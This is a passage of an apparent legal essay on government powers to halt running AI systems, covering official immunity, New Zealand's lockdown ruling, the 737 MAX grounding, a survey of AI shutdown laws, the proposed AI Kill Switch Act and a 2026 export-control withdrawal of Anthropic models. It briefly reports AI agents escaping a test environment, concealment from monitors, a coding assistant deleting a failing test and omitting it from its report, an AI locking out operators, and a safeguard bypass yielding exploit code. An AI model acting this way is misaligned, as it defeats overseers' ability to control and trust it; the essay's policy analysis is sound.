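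*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) shows how far the law protects regulators' discretionary decisions. In the 1980s, federal banking regulators pressed a failing Texas savings institution to replace its managers, without bringing formal proceedings, and then became closely involved in its daily business. Thomas Gaubert, its largest shareholder, sued the government for $100 million, alleging that the regulators' negligence had ruined the institution. The Supreme Court held that even day-to-day decisions of this kind could be discretionary, because the regulators made them for reasons of policy. An emergency decision to halt an AI system would easily count as discretionary on the same grounds.

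The operator's best reply would be that nobody has discretion to do what the law forbids. This argument works if the operator can point to a specific prohibition, but it is harder to make if the statute does not mention shutting down AI systems. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether an official keeps the protection when he violates the Constitution. The Act also excludes claims for interference with contract rights, and an official who makes a supplier cut off its customer could naturally be described as interfering with their contract.

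In June 2025 the Supreme Court removed another of the government's defences in *Martin v. United States*. FBI agents had broken down the door of the wrong house in Atlanta, and the family who lived there sued. An appeals court had held that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, barred part of the suit. The justices unanimously rejected that argument, but they sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider how the discretionary-function exception applied, so the family might still not be compensated.

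The Westfall Act does not cover claims that an official violated the Constitution. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed such a claim for damages against federal narcotics agents who had searched a man's home and arrested him without a warrant. It later allowed a congressional employee's claim of sex discrimination and a claim about a prisoner's medical treatment, but it has allowed no new types since. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it told lower courts to refuse any new type of claim if there was reason to think Congress was better placed to create it. It repeated this in *Goldey v. Fields* (June 2025), rejecting a prisoner's claim that guards had beaten him. A company's suit over a halted AI service would differ from the three original cases much more than that prisoner's did.

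Even a claim that survived this would face the defense of qualified immunity. *Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition*, a *Texas Law Review* article, explains that an official is liable for violating a constitutional right only if the right was "clearly established". Courts usually look for an earlier decision on similar facts, and there can be none for the first emergency shutdown of an AI system. A court may also dismiss the suit without deciding whether the shutdown was constitutional, which would leave the next official to order one with the same protection. The article argues that the Supreme Court's efforts to spare officials from litigation abridge the right to petition the government. It draws on the period when people commonly obtained redress by petition, as Little did to get his money back.

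A federal regulator can still be personally liable if he acted outside the scope of his employment, perhaps to help a competitor who was paying him, or if Congress has created a claim against individual officials. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), for example, the Supreme Court held that a statute on religious freedom allowed damages suits against them. Officials can also be dismissed or prosecuted, and a judge can punish one who defies a court order. State officials are more exposed because a federal statute, section 1983, allows people to sue them for constitutional violations, though they too have qualified immunity and their employers usually pay.

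Outside these situations, a federal regulator who halts an AI system in good faith is very unlikely to have to pay damages, even if he had no power to do it. In the earlier illustration, this means *q* is close to zero. The threat Gross relied on to make officials hesitate has therefore almost disappeared for the officials most likely to face this decision, and they didn't have to disclose anything or ask forgiveness to escape it.

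Immunity from damages does not give officials powers they lack, so the operator can still ask a federal court to set the order aside. Sovereign immunity generally does not prevent this when the operator seeks no money. If the court acts within days, its ruling may help the operator more than a judgment against an official who could never have paid its losses, but the operator would not recover the revenue it had already lost.

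### Nine days in New Zealand

A court may also declare that the government acted unlawfully and order nothing more. New Zealand's High Court did this in *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (2020), after ministers and officials told the whole country to stay at home several days before anyone made a legal order requiring it.

On 23 March 2020, with Covid-19 cases doubling within days, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that New Zealand would enter its highest alert level in 48 hours. Section 70 of the Health Act 1956 gave the necessary powers to medical officers of health, and the Director-General of Health, Ashley Bloomfield, could perform their role. On 25 March he made an order closing most premises and forbidding people to congregate in outdoor places of recreation. No order required people to stay at home until he made a second one on 3 April.

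In between, the government spoke as if the requirement already existed. An alert to mobile phones told people that they "MUST" stay from then on wherever they spent that night. The police commissioner said that people who refused might end up on "a very cool bench in a police cell". By 30 March the police had arrested three people for what he called persistent breaches. Prosecutors brought 25 charges under health and civil defence legislation during the nine days, although the judges did not know whether the Health Act charges related to staying at home.

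When Andrew Borrowdale challenged the lockdown in court, the government's lawyers replied that the announcements were only guidance, which people had followed voluntarily. The three judges did not believe this, and noted that they had understood the announcements as law at the time. The government had used the word "must" and threatened enforcement, and the Prime Minister had spoken with the full authority of her office. The lawyers also argued that a right is limited only when somebody enforces the limit. The judges answered that, on that view, a proclamation against going to church would not restrict religious freedom until the police arrested a worshipper.

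The government's better, fallback argument was that the announcements were themselves an exercise of Bloomfield's power, since section 70 did not require a written order. But only Bloomfield could use that power, and in his own statements he had "urged" and "encouraged" people to stay at home, so he plainly did not think he had ordered them to. The judges held that when a power is backed by criminal penalties, an official cannot exercise it by implication or after the event.

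The judges rejected Borrowdale's other claims. They held that all three of Bloomfield's health orders were lawful, and that he had not improperly let other officials decide which businesses were essential. They also rejected a comparison with *Fitzgerald v Muldoon* (1976), in which a New Zealand court found that Prime Minister Muldoon had broken the Bill of Rights 1688 by announcing that employers could stop paying compulsory pension contributions. Muldoon had claimed to suspend a law that only Parliament could change, whereas the government in 2020 already had the necessary power but had forgotten, or not realised, that it had to use it.

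The judges found the question of a remedy "finely balanced". The restrictions had been necessary and proportionate, Bloomfield could have imposed them lawfully by signing a document, and the problem was long over. The judges nevertheless declared that the requirement to stay at home had been contrary to the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act for nine days, from 26 March to 3 April, because no law prescribed it. In its summary, the High Court called the requirement "justified, but unlawful". Borrowdale had not asked for damages and the judges awarded none, so people who had stayed at home when the law did not require it bore any losses themselves.

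Borrowdale appealed only on the claims he had lost, according to 1News' *Court of Appeal rejects 2020 Covid-19 lockdown was illegal* (2021), so the ruling on the nine days stood. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in November 2021 but was more critical of the government on one point, finding that ministers themselves seemed to have exempted some businesses from closure, according to the New Zealand Law Society's account of the decision. If they did so without Bloomfield's approval or other legal authority, those exemptions were probably unlawful too.

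The University of Auckland's *Lockdown 'only a little bit' unlawful* (2020) praises the outcome because a legal challenge keeps a well-meaning government from setting a precedent that a worse one could use. That benefit is real, and it did not require a finding that anyone had acted in bad faith. It is much more doubtful that a declaration would deter a government that did act in bad faith.

McCardle would let the executive act contrary to enacted law in an emergency if a court finds that its action fits fundamental constitutional principles. He is arguing against the view he sees in the High Court's remark about "keeping a weather eye on the rule of law" in emergencies. Under his proposal, the crisis must be imminent, obvious to a reasonable citizen, and a threat to democratic society or to many people's rights. The measure must be proportionate and have no realistic alternative. The court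 then weighs these factors against the rights and procedures that the measure violates.

McCardle does not apply his test to the nine days, but a court that did might well have upheld the restrictions, since the High Court had already found them necessary and proportionate and nobody had a realistic alternative to a lockdown. That result would be awkward, because Bloomfield could easily have made the restrictions lawful by signing the second order on 25 March. McCardle says that governments should not be held back by "administrative technicalities", and a missing order may look like one. It mattered to the High Court because a person who risks arrest for leaving the house ought to be able to find out what the law forbids. The test would work better if it asked whether the government had any realistic way to achieve the same result lawfully. Lincoln could argue in 1861 that he had none while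 Congress was away, but New Zealand's government could not argue this, and its lawyers never claimed that it had needed to break the law.

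## Which laws let a public authority stop a running AI system

In an emergency, an AI regulator is more likely to lack the power it needs than to leave a power unused, as New Zealand's government did. Few laws let a public authority stop an AI system that is already running. Aviation regulators have had a comparable power over aircraft for decades, and its best-known recent use shows what a fairly complete power looks like.

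### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On 13 March the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred US airlines from flying the model and closed US airspace to it.

A federal statute lets the head of the FAA issue such an order at once, with or without notice, if he believes an emergency in air safety requires it. He must then begin a formal proceeding immediately, and people with a substantial interest in the order can ask a court of appeals to review it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting dangerous technology, treats the grounding as a pure example of an emergency halt. It applied immediately to every aircraft of the type, except that planes already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing". The FAA had only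 a few days' preliminary evidence, and nobody had yet established what caused the crashes.

The FAA had the power to ground the model but was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so, after China on 11 March and the European regulator on 12 March.

The ban lasted until November 2020. It set no date for the aircraft to return to service and did not make their return depend on the accident investigations. The FAA lifted the ban once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The main fault was in the flight-control software and how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots, so airlines needed new software and new training. The Senate's final decree had no end date either, but a consul using it had no comparable way to know when his task was over.

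A court can block a regulator's emergency order, as happened to the US Department of the Interior in 2010. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the first order.

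An AI regulator could defend a halt more easily if it stopped only one model. All copies of a model share its faults, as all 737 MAX aircraft shared a design, so a dangerous failure in one copy is good evidence about the rest. A regulator that also halted similar models from other developers would be in a situation closer to the Interior Department's.

### Seven binding rules in forty documents

Perez searched forty documents that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, for rules on stopping AI systems. Such a rule had to give a public authority the power to order a halt, require a private party to carry one out, or require developers to build in the ability to halt. Seven documents contained a binding rule of at least one of these kinds. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, applied to systems in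 operation.

The gap is narrower than the figure of seven in forty suggests. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards or company commitments, few of which anyone would expect to contain enforceable powers. Without those twelve, and with the chatbot laws counted as one, seven of the remaining sixteen have a binding rule. Perez also excludes laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern older activities now using AI. Yet California's motor vehicle department used its licensing powers in 2023 to suspend Cruise's driverless-taxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. A public authority may therefore have power over an AI system that drives a car but not over one that gives medical advice.

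The figure of three is more informative, and even those three laws differ greatly in what an official can do.

| Law | Who can order a halt | When | What the order reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 79–83 | National market surveillance authorities | After finding a breach of the Act or a risk | The system's sale or use |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | The European Commission | When it considers this necessary and appropriate | The availability of a general-purpose model |
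| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, article 60 | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI, article 40 | The science minister | After an investigation finds a breach | The violation, which may require stopping a service |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, article 12 | The responsible state agencies | When necessary, after a serious incident | The running system |
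| China, generative AI measures, article 21 | The relevant regulators | If the provider refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious | The service |

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires a stop button. Under article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must let human overseers interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it. Under article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think using the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it. Both duties fall on private parties, and officials cannot use the stop button themselves.

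Under the EU AI Act, national authorities use the rules on unsafe products. Article 79 requires an authority that finds a system in breach of the Act to order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. If the operator does not, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and article 83 covers formal faults such as missing documentation.

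Perez classifies these as powers over whether a product is on the market, which seems a little strict. The Act defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have, so an authority can force an operator to switch one off. The more serious weakness is speed, because an authority has to evaluate the system before it can set a deadline, though that deadline can be much shorter than fifteen days.

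Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that other firms build their products on. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 is the only binding rule in the survey that specifically covers such models, and one order under it could affect thousands of products at once.

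Korea's article 60, from 2020, comes closest to an emergency power. The head of any central agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that firms install a shutdown function, so a firm told to activate one might not have it. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no body responsible for exercising it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only to fund research into how to implement it.

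Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension without waiting for the firm to fail to act. A separate rule for systems already running when the law took effect lets the authority request suspension if it finds a risk of serious harm, even before an incident.

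China's rules mainly control information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses. Rules on human-like chatbots that took effect in July 2026 go further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. This record-keeping requirement is one of the few provisions anywhere on what to preserve when a system stops.

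None of these laws specifies the order in which to shut down a complex system's parts, or what must happen before it can run again. A 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows why the state in which a machine is left matters. An engineer had parked an oil train on a slope for the night, and a fire broke out in its locomotive. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, but it had been supplying air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people. Canada's regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

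The United States has no federal statute for halting an AI system. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export controls. Executive Order 14,409, signed the same month, created no power to order a halt. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade its controls, but neither state can interrupt the model. The closest American rule to a binding stop is in California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

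### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The shortage of legal powers matters most if it is the reason dangerous systems keep running. Perez tested this with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 using questions he had fixed beforehand. He settled disagreements by rules he had registered before applying them to the full set, and decided the cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

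Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. In the other 241, companies and other private institutions withdrew it 76 times, agencies and governments ordered a stop 58 times, and courts did so 41 times. Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off 34 times. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it 32 times. Public authorities, including courts, stopped the system in 99 incidents, about 8% of the total.

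Perez also classified what could have stopped the system in the other 972 cases. Neither he nor the models classified any of them as impossible to stop in principle. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. The remaining 632 lacked something needed for a stop, and 506 of those lacked legal or institutional authority rather than technology. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers and litigants documented its faults for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

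The pattern reverses for autonomous systems. In 30 of the 35 such cases where something was missing, it was the technology. Most shutdown proposals are about these systems, and a power to order a halt is useless if nobody can carry it out. This is a good argument for requiring developers to build a way to stop their systems, as well as letting officials order them to use it.

The evidence for that is thin, however. Only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. The missing technology was often something that could have interrupted an accident in progress, as when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. A regulator could still have ordered such cars off the road afterwards, as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

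Perez acknowledges several other limits. The database contains only reported incidents, and people rarely report harms that were prevented, so 80% is not the rate for AI systems in general. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. He had also decided in advance to classify harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. A reader who thinks the main problem is that software cannot reliably detect such content would move many of the 506 cases to the other category.

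A stop is also hard to distinguish from a late reaction. Perez counted it as a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not when a shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child. His finding that institutions do most of the stopping seems robust, since they account for 209 of the 241 stops. The four-to-one ratio of legal to technical gaps depends much more on his classifications.

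### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create the missing capacity and authority to stop a running AI system. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It would apply to firms that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

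These firms would have to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider whether to require graduated measures, such as slowing a system or moving its users to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

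A firm would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Any of the following would count if it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
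- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that such an incident had occurred and order the firm to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The firm would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify affected users as far as it could. The department would then verify that the firm had complied and report to Congress.

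The firm would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and not answering would count as a refusal. The firm could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The maximum daily penalty would be nearly fifteen times the roughly $1.4 million a day that the smallest firm the bill covers would earn from its system.

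This would be a statutory exception much like the one for dangerous buildings in Britain's Building Act, where the authority acts immediately and a court considers the matter afterwards. It also resembles the FAA's power but differs from it in two important ways.

Under the bill, the Secretary would have to find that an incident had already occurred, whereas the FAA needs only an emergency. If the model behind the pharmacy chain's advice service began recommending dangerous doses, the Secretary probably could not order a halt until ten customers had died or the damage had reached $100 million, because bad advice is an error rather than a hidden goal or sabotage. The bill also does not specify when or how an order ends. The FAA told airlines exactly what they had to fix, while an AI developer under this bill might have to negotiate the conditions for resuming business.

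The bill might not have covered the event that made it urgent. Two days before its introduction, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the shutdown power as applying to deployed models. A lawyer could argue that the agents' conduct stopped being part of a test once they escaped, since the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. The lawyer would have more trouble with the requirement that the firm offer the system to others, because OpenAI had not released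 the model.

The July text does not compensate users who lose a service or protect a firm whose customers sue it for obeying an order. The firm would have some defence, because contract law often excuses a party when a government order prevents it from performing. But the outcome would depend on each contract, and TechTarget advises business customers to consider shutdowns when they negotiate with AI suppliers. The bill would let only the developer seek reconsideration or review, so a hospital that relied on the halted system would be worse off than the developer. The Building Act is better on compensation, because a council that uses its emergency power may have to pay the people it harms.

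By late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post that month, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. In September Senator John Kennedy had announced a separate bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators of both parties doubted any AI bill would pass soon. Senator Mark Warner told reporters that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

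### Britain and California

In Britain, members of the House of Lords called in early September 2026 for a shutdown power, which they considered a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). An amendment backed by the MP Alex Sobel would have let the government shut AI systems down as a last resort. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, and the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*).

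According to Slashdot's summary, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available or other developers built it elsewhere. This objection is strong if the danger is an attack from abroad, because the attacker does not need British access to the model, but much weaker if the danger comes from how people in Britain use the system. If a pharmacy's AI advice service were giving patients in Leeds dangerous advice, stopping it there would make them safer even if the same service kept running in Ohio.

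Sobel also has a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government opposed this bill too (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

In October the government put forward a narrower measure of its own, a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Neither account mentions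 a power to shut anything down. Inspection could give a regulator the evidence to justify a halt, but the regulator would need authority from elsewhere to order one.

In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. Unlike Lieu's bill, it gave no official the power to order a halt in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

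The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (LAist, 2026) treats the kill switch as the most important of them. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

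Congress could also limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would as introduced stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A shutdown power does not obviously fall into any of those three categories, but a state would find it much harder to use one well if it couldn't require developers to report incidents. An outline published in November by one of the bill's sponsors would let states keep stricter laws.

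### Vague triggers and routine use

The most persistent objection to these proposals is that they are vague. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

Lieu's bill specifies who may act, but does not always define clearly when. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage is a clear threshold, but concealment and loss of control have no minimum level of harm. Read literally, those two terms could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished and omits the deletion from its report. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown in such a case. Even so, a firm could not predict when it might receive an order, and a court would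 have few criteria for judging one.

Deciding what to shut off is partly a technical question. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that an intervention can be as narrow as disconnecting one chip or as broad as cutting power to a data centre, and that broader interventions cause more collateral damage. Before ordering one, an official needs to know where the incident is coming from, what least disruptive measure would end it, and who controls that measure. Under Lieu's bill, orders go to the firm that offers the system, but that firm may not control every part that has to stop.

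Officials might also come to use an emergency power for ordinary purposes, as Israel's government used emergency regulations in labour disputes. Lieu's bill gives some grounds for this worry. The Secretary would revise the definitions of covered firms and systems every year, and could extend the power to many more of them without a new vote in Congress. Firms would also have to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or the system's terms of service. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a covered incident, but once firms were able to suspend users in this way, officials might want to use that ability against ordinary offenders.

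An opinion piece in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, argues that mandatory kill switches for AI agents would themselves threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with a built-in way for investigators to read messages. The comparison seems weak for hosted models, since developers can already cut off access to their own services and Lieu's bill would not give the government a key. The comparison would be more persuasive if regulators required remote shutdown controls in chips or power equipment, because an attacker who took over those controls could do great damage.

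The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked its operators out. Ordering those operators to shut it down would accomplish little, which is a reason not to rely on shutdown orders alone. But among the incidents Perez studied, he found only two in which a system resisted an attempt to stop or correct it.

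Supporters mostly reply that the danger is already here. In an August interview, Lieu argued that advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (summarised in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He has also said that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

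Lieu's point about process is the best answer to the charge of vagueness, because without a statute the government may use some other power. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument, made after the events of June 2026, that the United States already has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it. Even a loosely drafted statute would improve on this if it named its triggers, required a report to Congress and gave a right of review.

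It would not justify every clause in Lieu's bill, though. Congress could set a minimum level of harm for the two open-ended triggers, let the Secretary act on strong evidence that the harm was imminent, and make each order lapse unless the Secretary renewed it and gave reasons. These changes would answer much of the criticism about vagueness and routine use and bring the power closer to the one the FAA used in 2019.

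## Government requests and orders whose legal basis is unclear

In June 2026 the US government wanted to keep foreigners from using two new AI models. It had no statute for halting AI systems, so it used an export statute. Two weeks later another company held back a model at the government's request, and in December journalists reported a request to pause a line of research. No court has ruled on any of these episodes.

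### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

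At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department ordered it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Perez cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government had demanded an override, in this case a restriction on who could use the models, but Anthropic had to halt them to comply.

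The government was reacting to a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code to exploit one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) summarises the administration's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. By Sacks's account, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

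Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a flaw, developers could release almost no models. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so other researchers can repeat the test. The government disclosed no specific finding. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026).

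On 26 June Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, having trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

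### Whether using a model is an export

The government did not publish its letter of 12 June, but Bloomberg did four days later. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cover every foreigner.

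Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Commerce cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

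That regulation gives weak support to a ban on Canadians. The interim-controls provision fits better, since Congress expected Commerce to use it by informing individual companies. But it applies to technologies that several departments have already identified together, and Kessler testified that this letter had no interagency review. He said none was required, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licence applications. A court might well ask whether that reasoning also covers the earlier step of identifying the technology.

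A more basic problem is that people who use a model over the internet never receive it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if somebody "releases" the technology or its source code. Fable users see only the model's answers, not its code or weights. The Commerce Department issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

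Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that engineers can likewise, with effort, work out source code from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

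Rozenshtein was more generous to the government and called its legal framework "facially plausible". He suggested that some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, and it turned out that Commerce had imposed controls on the models rather than on any category of answer. Commerce's case is probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom can handle the weights, but they were a tiny share of the people who lost access.

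### Why no court decided

Most businesses that think a federal agency has exceeded its powers can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from that statute. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or lies plainly outside the department's powers, though the second argument rarely works. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court required a Chinese textile firm on a trade blacklist to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific prohibition in the Export Control Reform Act, which the firm could not do.

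Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. Ignoring it would have been much riskier than suing over it, since a wilful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The American company makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). In its complaint, excerpted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model, but it sued the government rather than Anthropic. It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

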